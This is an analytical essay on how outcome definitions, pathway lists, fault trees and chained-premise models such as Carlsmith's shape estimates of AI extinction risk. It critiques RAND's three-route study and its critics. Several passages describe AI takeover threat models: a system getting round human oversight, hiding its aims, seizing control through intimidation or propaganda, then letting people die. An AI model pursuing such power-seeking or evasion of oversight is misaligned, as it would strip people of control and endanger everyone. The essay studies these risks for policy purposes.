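# How the framing of extinction pathways and doubts affects perceived AGI risk and policy attention

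## What is being estimated, and when is an estimate too reassuring?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. Several companies are trying to build both, and scientists disagree about whether doing so could cause human extinction. In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the ways humanity might die out, notes that many other research leaders think such an outcome highly unlikely.

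People on both sides often state their view as a percentage. These percentages can look comparable when they aren't, because each depends on which outcome the forecaster has in mind, which routes to it the question brings up, and how the forecaster handles reasons for doubt.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and loss of control

Extinction means the death of every human being. To cause it, a catastrophe would have to reach people in every environment they inhabit and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. One team of modellers cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, which would still not be extinction.

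An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment. The most common definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the drastic and permanent destruction of its potential for desirable development. Critics doubt that most people would share Bostrom's idea of a desirable future. Intelligent machines that outlived us might also count as survivors if the definition is read literally.

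Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that hold decisive power. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how it might lead to extinction. Developers build a very capable system whose goals are not fully "aligned" with human ones. Human oversight is an obstacle to those goals, so the system gets round it. It then pursues its goals, for instance by altering the earth's environment on a large scale, and people die because those goals do not include keeping them alive. The last step need not follow from the others, since a system could hold decisive power and leave people alive.

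One person can therefore hold a single set of beliefs and honestly report three numbers. Suppose a forecaster divides the coming century as follows (the figures are invented):

| What happens | Chance | Extinction | Loss of control | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems take decisive power and everyone dies | 9% | yes | yes | yes |
| AI systems take decisive power and people live on, permanently without a say | 8% | no | yes | yes |
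| AI systems take decisive power and later hand it back | 3% | no | yes | no |
| People use AI to make a weapon that kills everyone | 2% | yes | no | yes |
| A small group uses AI to set up a permanent tyranny | 5% | no | no | yes |
| None of these | 73% | no | no | no |
| Total for each outcome | | 11% | 20% | 24% |

This forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 11%, of loss of control at 20%, and of existential catastrophe at 24%. If one journalist reported the 11% figure and another the 24% figure, they would seem to have interviewed people who disagree.

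An estimate of AI risk depends on which causes it counts, as well as which outcomes. The online essay *against if anyone builds it everyone dies* gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and maybe an 8% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way. If the two do not overlap, the total is between 10% and 11%, about four times the 2.6% that the essay calls "p(doom)".

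Careful scholars also switch between outcomes. ÓhÉigeartaigh warns that he may use "existential risk" and extinction risk interchangeably. He later reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, and that most of this comes from a one in ten chance of "extinction" from unaligned AI. Because the two figures have different labels, a reader who takes the one in ten on its own will take it for the chance that everybody dies.

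### What a probability means when there is no track record

Some threats have probabilities based on counting. Astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, which gives an estimated one in 120,000 chance of an impact of that size in the coming century. The long survival of the genus *Homo* supports an estimate that natural hazards have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping us out in any given year. No such count exists for AGI, because there are no past cases of its arrival.

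A probability for an event of this kind is a degree of belief. Someone who says 10% thinks the event is as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. The number reflects what that person knows, so two well-informed people can give different numbers and both report their beliefs accurately.

Some estimates are still more reasonable than others. Degrees of belief have to be consistent, so nobody can reasonably give extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe, which includes it. They should also change when new evidence comes in. But they can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. Forecasters can look back at all the days on which they gave a 10% chance of rain and see whether it rained on about one in ten of them. Extinction happens at most once, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that scholars "must fumble in the dark with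 what we have", and Ord offers his figures only as a guide to the right order of magnitude.

Strictly, p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

Public estimates of the probability of doom span nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust, which puts him far below most people who give a number. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, says 10% to 20%. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%.

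Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a "wild guess" from gut feeling. *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that he told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that 10% did not seem unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to arrive at a sound estimate. In the same interview he called a figure of only 1% foolish. But if nobody knows how to estimate the risk, it takes a further argument to show that 1% is a worse guess than 10%. LeCun has the same problem, since he also calls every guess a wild one and then ranks the danger below nuclear war.

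*‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has attacked Hinton's figure as "not grounded on science". If Huang means that no data set or tested model supports it, he is right, and Hinton would agree. But the same complaint applies to a very low figure. Declining to give a number does not avoid the difficulty either, because anyone who decides how much to spend on precautions implicitly assumes some level of risk.

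A p(doom) estimate also needs a time frame. Hinton's 10% to 20% refers to the coming decades. On *Newsnight*, he broadly agreed with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and who put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Hinton's two answers are consistent only if a large part of the danger falls in the first decade, which is roughly what he now believes. His time frame was once 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and is now perhaps ten or fewer.

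### Two kinds of framing

The framing of a question is the way in which somebody sets it up, and the word covers two different things.

Political scientists call it equivalence framing when the wording changes but the content stays the same. "A 10% chance of extinction by 2100" and "a 90% chance that humanity is still here in 2100" describe the same belief, provided that the first covers every cause. A person who finds the first alarming and the second comforting, and would act differently on them, has made a mistake, although the shift alone does not show which reaction was sound.

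The other kind, emphasis framing, changes what the audience considers. Axios sorts experts' worries into two broad paths, people turning AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives three: AI in warfare, loss of control, and AI that speeds up other sciences, such as biology, faster than people can understand or govern them. An accident in a laboratory where AI has made dangerous experiments easy would fit the third path on the longer list. It has no obvious place on the shorter list, because nobody meant harm and no system went out of control, so a forecaster who works from that list may never think of it.

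An estimate can change under emphasis framing without anyone having made a mistake. A longer list of extinction pathways may remind the forecaster of a real danger, in which case the higher estimate is a correction. It may also make a far-fetched scenario seem more likely just by describing it, in which case the lower estimate was better. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the evidence for the added pathway. The same applies to reasons for doubt, since someone who reads four of them before answering has received information that may be good or lopsided.

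Rewording an estimate often changes its content. Axios opened its article by reporting that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. Coxon's figure was more than 10%. "Non-zero" could mean 10% or one in a billion, so a reader who sees only that phrase misses most of the claim. By contrast, the 凤凰网科技 headline includes the 10% figure and an assurance that it is not scaremongering, but omits Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, which appears only in the body of the article.

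Both kinds of framing occur in surveys. In a poll of 2,778 AI researchers, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on how the question was worded.

### Too reassuring and too alarming

An assessment is too reassuring when it states a lower risk than its evidence and method can support. The error is in how the estimate was derived from the evidence, so a critic can look for it without waiting for the outcome.

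Suppose a bus inspector knows that one in ten buses with a certain crack in the axle will crash on a long run. The inspector finds the crack but certifies the risk as one in a hundred. That certificate is too reassuring even if the bus arrives safely. A second inspector examines a sound bus and rightly puts the risk at one in ten thousand. If that bus crashes, it is bad luck and doesn't make the certificate wrong.

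The distinction matters for extinction because the outcome can hardly ever settle which estimates were better. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to count it against the low forecasts. Another year of survival would not settle the question either, because almost everyone expected to survive, including people who put the risk at 20%.

The size of an estimate does not show whether it is too reassuring. An estimate of 20% is too reassuring if the evidence points to 50%, while an estimate of 0.1% may not be if the forecaster can defend every step behind it.

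An estimate can also be too alarming, with a stated risk higher than the evidence and method can support. This can happen when a condition is dropped. Suppose a researcher gives a 30% chance of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence this century, a 50% chance that someone does, and no chance of an AI catastrophe otherwise. The overall risk is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, so a headline of "30% risk of AI catastrophe" doubles it. Confusing one outcome with another can make an estimate either too alarming or too reassuring. Reporting the 24% in the table above as the chance that we all die would be too alarming, while reporting the 11% as the total danger would be too reassuring. Researchers at the RAND research institute have examined pathways one at a time. Adding up the risks from a few such pathways and presenting the sum as the total risk would also be too reassuring without an argument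 that nothing else matters.

A real accusation of this sort appears in the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours published an estimate that the risk of a severe, even existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence within a hundred years was between 1% and 10%. A commenter objected that more than 80% of specialists put the risk above 10%, and that readers of such ranges tend to remember the lowest number. If the charity meant to summarise specialists' views, and the commenter was right about those views, the summary was too reassuring.

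Both conditions are open to doubt. The commenter relied on private correspondence, which outsiders cannot check. The charity wrote "we estimate", which suggests it made its own judgement. It may have had reason to go lower, because people who choose to study a danger probably rate it higher than others do. Such a discount can be legitimate, but it needs to be stated so that readers can judge whether it is large enough to explain the gap.

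### The size of a risk and the caution it warrants

Hinton replied to Huang that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. In a comparison that Constantin quotes, Hinton said that if someone told you a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, you would not get on.

The bus example combines two questions that are better kept separate: how large the risk is and how much caution it calls for. The right amount of caution depends on the size of the risk, but also on how bad the outcome would be, what we would give up by taking the precaution, and how much of the risk it would remove. Removing a tenth of a 10% risk lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, as does removing all of a 1% risk. Two people whose risk estimates differ tenfold could therefore have equally good reason to support a proposed measure. Two people who agree on 10% could still disagree about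 a moratorium because only one of them expects AI to cure diseases.

Hinton's critics can answer that the passenger gives up very little by waiting for the next bus, while halting AI might mean giving up a great deal. His supporters can reply that the passenger can choose not to board, but nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that someone else builds. These arguments don't help determine whether the figure should be 10%.

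An estimate is too reassuring if the assessor lowers the probability of extinction because the remedy would be expensive, and too alarming if the assessor raises it because the stakes are high. One objection that ÓhÉigeartaigh collects is that talk of extinction could serve to justify pre-emptive military action or authoritarian government. This is a serious argument about what to do, but it gives no reason to think extinction is less likely. He himself considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly and still thinks the case for preventing it is strong.

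Huang also objects both to the evidence behind extinction predictions and to the effects of making them in public. In an interview reported in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), he said that predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years are not based on science and are irresponsible. The charge of irresponsibility could hold even if the estimate were right. Yet in the podcast interview in which he dismissed Hinton's predictions, Huang also said that AI laboratories that lack control of their systems should not ship them.

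## What is missed when extinction is assessed one pathway at a time?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon at RAND, examines three ways AI might kill everyone, each on its own. This method is useful because it forces the analyst to explain how people would actually die. But someone who finds that each route would be difficult may conclude that extinction is unlikely. That does not follow, because there may be other routes, and one route may make another easier.

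### What the RAND team asked and found

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead author Michael Vermeer writes that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. The team was interested only in the death of every human being, so a collapse of society would not count against the hypothesis. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone and did not consider whether it would try.

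The team thought that even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There are not enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

The team did not know whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and would not rule them out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the attacker would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

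The third route was geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis" and adds that AI's possible role is unclear.

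Vermeer's team also identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction. It would have to have extinction as its objective, gain control of relevant physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintain it had died. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build a system that has all four, perhaps without meaning to.

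Vermeer does not take this as a reason to stop developing AI, because people care a great deal about its benefits. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, which would make people safer whether or not AI is the threat. He also supports AI safety research, partly because it would reduce smaller and more certain harms.

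His summary of the findings is that it would be "very hard", though not impossible, for AI to kill everyone. The individual findings are less reassuring. The team ruled out extinction by nuclear war, could not reach a conclusion about pathogens, and found that extreme heating could kill everyone. One counterexample is enough to refute the hypothesis that no such scenario exists, and the team had found a candidate. It was still unclear whether AI would make that scenario any more likely.

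Little of this reached the wider public. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* had a headline saying that AI probably won't kill us all, and it described climate change as an unlikely route to extinction and pandemics as a bigger threat. A reader would not guess from it that deliberately heating the planet was the one route the RAND team called a true extinction threat.

The headline also replaced "hard" with "unlikely". The likelihood that AI will deliberately cause extinction depends on how hard that is, but also on how capable AIs are and how many of them try. The RAND team did not assess whether an AI would try, so it considered only the chance of success given an attempt, and it put no number on that. If the chance of an attempt is 10% and the chance that it succeeds is 20%, the risk is 2%. If no AI ever wants to kill everyone, the risk from deliberate attacks by AI is zero, however easy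 they would be. Neither side can therefore use the study as an estimate of overall risk.

The choice of starting hypothesis also matters. An AI threat with a one in five chance of killing everyone would be alarming, but it might not refute the hypothesis, because it is not "conclusively" a threat. The study could equally have started from the claim that no one can describe a defence that would conclusively save humanity from a hostile superintelligence, and three inconclusive case studies would not have refuted that claim either.

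### Routes that nobody has listed

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to draw public attention to such dangers, replied a month later in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that the RAND team gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate.

Commenters on the article defended RAND. One pointed out that the team had deliberately chosen a narrow scope. Another argued that a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools for causing mass extinction, so critics should start by naming a strategy the team had overlooked.

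Considering only three routes is defensible if the conclusion is equally narrow, such as "these three routes would be difficult". Vermeer's conclusion is broader, about whether AI could get rid of us at all. But he also argues that any method of killing everyone has to reach people on remote islands, in polar stations and in villages that have shut out strangers. That argument applies even to weapons nobody has thought of yet, so the Observatory's complaint about the length of the list doesn't answer it.

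The demand for a named pathway is reasonable up to a point. Without it, a critic could assign any probability to "something else" without defending it. But *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on combining storytelling with statistics in AI risk analysis, holds that analysts can't anticipate every pathway to extreme harm and so have to work with subsets. A military planner in 1930 who listed the ways to destroy a city in one raid would have had little reason to include the atomic bomb, because scientists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938. However, many other weapons that people imagined in 1930 never worked.

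An assessment should therefore include an entry for unlisted routes to extinction, with a probability and a reason for it. Leaving the entry out amounts to giving those routes a probability of zero, which almost nobody would defend. People easily make this mistake because they tend to give too little weight to whatever a list omits.

The Observatory also objected that the RAND team was trying to predict the plan of something vastly more intelligent than themselves. A chess player facing a much stronger opponent can expect to lose without being able to foresee the opponent's moves.

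This argument works better against some of the findings than others. The claim that the present stock of warheads could not irradiate all the world's farmland rests on the number of warheads, and a cleverer attacker would have no more of them, assuming the AI has only the weapons that exist today. The finding on pathogens is more vulnerable because it depends on how well an attacker could design a disease and get it to isolated places, and greater intelligence might solve those problems.

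If nobody can predict what a far more capable mind would do, nobody can be sure that it would kill us or that it wouldn't. This unpredictability is a reason to raise a very low estimate of extinction risk and to lower an estimate of 99%. By itself, it gives forecasters little reason to change an estimate that is already somewhere in the middle.

### Control first, killing later

The Observatory's most important objection is that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later, whereas the RAND team imagined an AI that sets out to kill everyone while people can still resist. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory they want. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which by its figures killed 1,150 of the country's nine million people, about 0.01%, and led the Netherlands to surrender. An AI might take control in the same way, by showing enough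 strength to make resistance seem pointless. It might also spread propaganda, or steal money and hire people. Once in control, it could bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time.

The Rotterdam figure understates how many people died in the conquest. German troops had been fighting in the country for four days, thousands of soldiers were already dead, and the bombing worked as a threat because a large army stood behind it. An AI would need some equivalent of that army. Still, all the Dutch soldiers and civilians who died in those days made up less than 0.1% of the population, so the example does support the claim that taking control can require far fewer deaths than extinction.

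What happened afterwards partly supports the Observatory. The occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, which they could not have done while the Dutch army was holding them off. But they lost control after five years because armies elsewhere in the world could drive them out. An AI would face such armies unless it controlled the whole world.

Control would make several of the RAND team's four requirements easier to meet. An AI in control would already run the important physical systems, and it would have much less need to hide. It would still have to survive without human maintainers, but it could spend decades preparing and have people build the machines that would replace them.

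An AI system that already runs the world's land, water and energy might cause extinction without having that objective. It could let people die as a side effect of its other goals, as in ÓhÉigeartaigh's account of loss of control. The Sociable quotes the RAND team's view that extinction would not be plausible in any of its three scenarios unless somebody was seeking it. That is easier to believe of an attacker facing resistance, because people in isolated places would survive unless the attacker deliberately found them.

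A commenter on the Observatory's article objected that loss of control does not make it any easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, and that bringing it up moves the goalposts. A defender of the article replied that whoever controls a population can do as they like with it, and that an AI would not need to hurry, since it could have billions of years.

The commenter is right about the existing warheads, though an AI in control could have more made. The point about goalposts is partly right. The Observatory calls loss of control "the most important existential AI threat model", but in the previous section's invented forecast, everyone died in fewer than half of the cases in which AI systems took power. Rotterdam shows how easily a conqueror can gain control, but not how likely an AI in control would be to let everybody die.

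The "billions of years" argument also depends on people never regaining control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. The argument that an AI could take its time applies fully only to the second group. In the first, the AI might have years or only days, and people would be trying to stop it.

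RAND researchers have since examined loss of control as a danger in its own right. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues that emergency response protocols could help reduce the risk. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes four exercises in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. This work makes it harder to accuse RAND of ignoring the subject, but the extinction study on its own addresses only what an AI could do to a world that is still defending itself.

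### Slow routes and unintended ones

The RAND scenarios are all attacks, in which someone or something decides to kill everyone and then tries to do it. Other writers have described ways people might lose their future without any such decision.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and has a single main cause, such as a superintelligence that pursues the wrong goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over years until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

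Her main example is set in 2040. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on how to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier problems would have been an existential threat by itself.

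Kasirzadeh considers the objection that this is a collapse, and that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Her reply shows that a collapse could be global, but not that it would be permanent, let alone kill everyone, and the world did recover from the disruption of COVID-19. The people least dependent on global networks would also be the most likely to survive, and these are the same scattered communities that made extinction look so difficult to the RAND team.

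According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), the missing steps are explanations of why efforts to stop a disaster would fail and why people would be unable to survive, adapt or preserve what they need. Anyone who argues that the disaster would end in extinction has to supply these explanations, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the others. By that standard, Kasirzadeh's scenario adds more to the risk of existential catastrophe than to that of extinction.

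It may add something to both, however. The RAND team, quoted in The Sociable, remarked that a much smaller human population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people had survived to carry on. A slow decline could also make people more vulnerable. A pandemic that a healthy society would contain might wipe out one that has lost its hospitals, power supply and ability to cooperate. Someone who assesses the pandemic alone and assumes today's defences will miss this.

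Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, approach the problem of incomplete lists differently. They sort scenarios of "omnicide", their word for the killing of all or almost all humans, by who, if anyone, intended it. They tell one story for each of five classes, which are omnicide that nobody intended and omnicide intended by a state, an institution, individuals or an AI.

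| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Does anyone aim at killing everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over the economy and politics, solar panels replace farms, and people starve | No |
| States | Automated defence systems answer each other's attacks until a border conflict becomes a world war | No |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases pathogens, hoping to bargain with its private vaccine | No |
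| Individuals | Small groups rehearse an attack in simulated worlds and then carry it out | Yes |
| AI | AI systems win a war for control, keep the survivors content, and later use them as raw material | Yes, once the AI systems no longer need people |

Critch and Tsimerman call their five classes exhaustive. This is true in the sense that every killing is either intended or not, so even a new weapon would fall within one of them. But the classes don't list specific routes to extinction, so an analyst could consider all five and still overlook the route that mattered. The scheme also covers only killing. They leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, which could end humanity without anyone being killed, and apologise in case the omission is a mistake.

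The classes are most useful for checking what another list has left out. The RAND team thought its three routes would lead to extinction only if somebody sought it. In three of the five stories nobody seeks extinction, and in the AI story the killing comes after the AI systems have won control. A forecaster who relied on the RAND list alone would most obviously miss wars that escalate out of control and economies that stop providing for people.

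The stories are weaker as evidence that everyone would die. The war between states kills "almost all humans", the company's pathogens kill most, and the attack by individuals kills "most or all". The starvation story ends with most of the remaining people dying. The RAND team considered the step from killing almost everyone to killing everyone the hardest part of extinction, and Critch and Tsimerman mostly pass over it. They wrote the stories to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. A plausible outline may be enough for that purpose, but estimating a probability would require more.

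Some researchers give a high combined probability to the slow and fast routes. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* expects AI to surpass human intelligence in roughly five years unless the world changes course. The contributor writes that it could be "more likely than not" that humanity then loses all its power and dies out, either quickly through a rogue AI or through gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose their hold on the economy, politics and culture. Someone who accepts that view would learn little about the total risk from a list of sudden attacks.

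### Adding the routes together

Fault trees are a standard engineering method for combining routes to a failure. A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works back to the events that could cause it. Branches meet at an OR gate if any one event is enough to cause the outcome, and at an AND gate if several events must occur together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes how such a tree can identify the critical combinations of failures and yield a probability for the outcome. A list of separate extinction pathways is a tree with a single OR gate at the top, which makes it a disjunctive model.

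Suppose an analyst gives three listed routes probabilities of 1%, 2% and 0.5% over the coming century. (These numbers are invented and are not RAND's.) If the routes are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995 ≈ 0.965,

so the chance that at least one leads to extinction is about 3.5%. Each route looks minor, and the total is still nearly twice the largest of them.

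Now suppose the analyst adds a single 5% entry to cover all routes not on the list. The chance of avoiding everything becomes 0.965 × 0.95, or about 0.917, and the risk rises to about 8.3%. More than half of that total comes from an entry with no scenario behind it. A critic may fairly ask why the entry is 5% and not 0.5%, which would give a total of about 4%, but leaving the entry out also requires a reason.

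Both totals depend on assuming independence, which would be reasonable if the routes had unrelated causes. But if every route requires the same AI to gain control first, none can happen without that event, and all become much more likely once it occurs.

To see the effect, suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI gains control, and that all four entries depend on it. The individual figures stay the same if, once the AI is in control, the listed routes have chances of 10%, 20% and 5%, and the unlisted ones 50%. If these are independent of one another given control, the chance that at least one succeeds is

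1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66.

Multiplying by the 10% chance of control gives a total of about 6.6%.

This is lower than 8.3% because the routes now overlap. In some of the cases where one route would have killed everyone, another would have done so anyway. If the four individual figures are right, the total must lie between 5% and 8.5%. It is 5% if the other routes succeed only in cases where the unlisted ones do too, and 8.5% if no two routes ever succeed together. With these inputs the simple calculation slightly overstated the risk, so a shared cause doesn't show that its result was too low.

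The individual figures may well be wrong, however, if the analyst estimated each one separately. Someone who gives pathogens 2% may be picturing an AI that has to evade the police, deceive laboratories and outrun public health services. An AI in control would face far fewer of these obstacles, and it could try several methods, in turn or at once. If it wanted everyone dead and could keep trying until something worked, the total risk of extinction would approach 10%, the chance of its gaining control. If it had no reason to kill people and took care to leave them what they need, the total could be close to zero.

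An OR gate counts only the routes that would succeed alone, so it also omits attacks that would work only in combination. The RAND team conceded, according to The Sociable, that a capable enemy might realistically use several methods together. For instance, a pathogen would not have to remain more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. Representing this in a fault tree requires a separate AND gate, joining two attacks that an analyst may already have dismissed individually.

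Multiplying the survival rates of separate attacks can also overstate how many people they would kill together. If one attack leaves one person in 10,000 alive, and a second does the same to the survivors, a world of eight billion people is reduced to about 80, far fewer than the few thousand who could revive the species. But this calculation assumes that the survivors of the first attack are a random sample of humanity. In reality they would tend to be the most isolated people, and isolation might protect them from the second attack too.

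Current methods often analyse pathways individually, which makes it hard to represent how risks combine and amplify one another. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) lists this among the problems that remain unsolved, and its authors think the most pressing need is for methods of modelling failures that are correlated across several AI systems. A better diagram of the pathways would not settle every disagreement, because people dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes. One such dispute is whether AI would take control before killing people.

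The best policy depends on which structure is right. Sienicki and Sienicki write that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that pathway, but that claims about the overall risk must also consider alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities. In the example with a 10% chance of control, closing all three listed routes would reduce the total from 6.6% to 5%, while halving the chance that an AI gains control would reduce it to 3.3%. Vermeer's proposals on warheads, greenhouse gases and pandemics address the routes, and his support for AI safety research addresses the chance of control. If the routes were independent, closing the three listed ones would instead cut the total from 8.3% to 5%, so those proposals would reduce the risk of extinction by AI about twice as much. They would also protect people from nuclear wars and pandemics that did not involve AI.

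## Does multiplying a chain of conditions make the risk look too small?

A fault tree can also describe one route to disaster in detail, as a series of conditions that must all hold. The analyst estimates how likely each condition is if the earlier ones are met, then multiplies the probabilities. Such a conjunctive model can give a low result even when no single condition looks unlikely. For example, six conditions at 60% each give a total probability of less than 5%. Some people think these low estimates are an artefact of the method, while others think they reflect how much would have to go wrong.

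### Carlsmith's six premises

The most widely discussed model of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith (2021) wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith worries that problems with their objectives will lead some of them to seek power in ways nobody intended.

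| Premise (by 2070) | Chance if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
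| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each percentage is conditional on the rows above it. The 40% in the fifth row, for instance, is the chance of permanent disempowerment in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The total of about 5% covers only this kind of catastrophe. It leaves out people using AI as a weapon and anything that happens after 2070.

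In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, but small changes would be enough. Raising each premise by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 ≈ 12.7%.

Lowering each premise's probability by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence whether a premise is 55% or 75% likely, yet the totals differ almost eightfold. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to 40%, and he reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

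Adding ten points to a premise's probability raises the total most when the premise is unlikely. For the third or fifth premise, the total rises by a quarter, to 6.4%, while for the second it rises only to 5.8%. Later events have tested the first premise most. Carlsmith gave it 65% in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and a reader who now considers it certain would get 7.9% without changing anything else.

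### Three errors under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author with Nate Soares of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" about ten years ago for a way of making almost any event look improbable. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky's ideas are influential, quotes him as dividing the fallacy into three errors. They are worth separating because an estimate can contain one without the others.

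One error is failing to update enough on the earlier stages. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that disaster happens only if four safeguards all fail. If AI is hard to control, each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. A forecaster who considers each safeguard separately will give it a 50% chance of failing and conclude that the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But once the first has failed, AI is probably hard to control, so the second has an 82% chance of failing too. For the third and fourth, the chances rise to 89% and 90%. The correct risk is therefore about 33%.

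Carlsmith lists this bias among the dangers of his own method, and says he raised his figure for the fourth premise a lot because he was assuming the second and third were true. Critics can still doubt that he went far enough. If the world has let AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage, probably after many smaller warnings, it may be bad at responding to warnings, and 40% for the fifth premise would then be too low. But a disaster on that scale might also alarm governments into acting. Carlsmith expects serious failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps worldwide bans, so reaching one stage of the route to catastrophe could make the next less likely.

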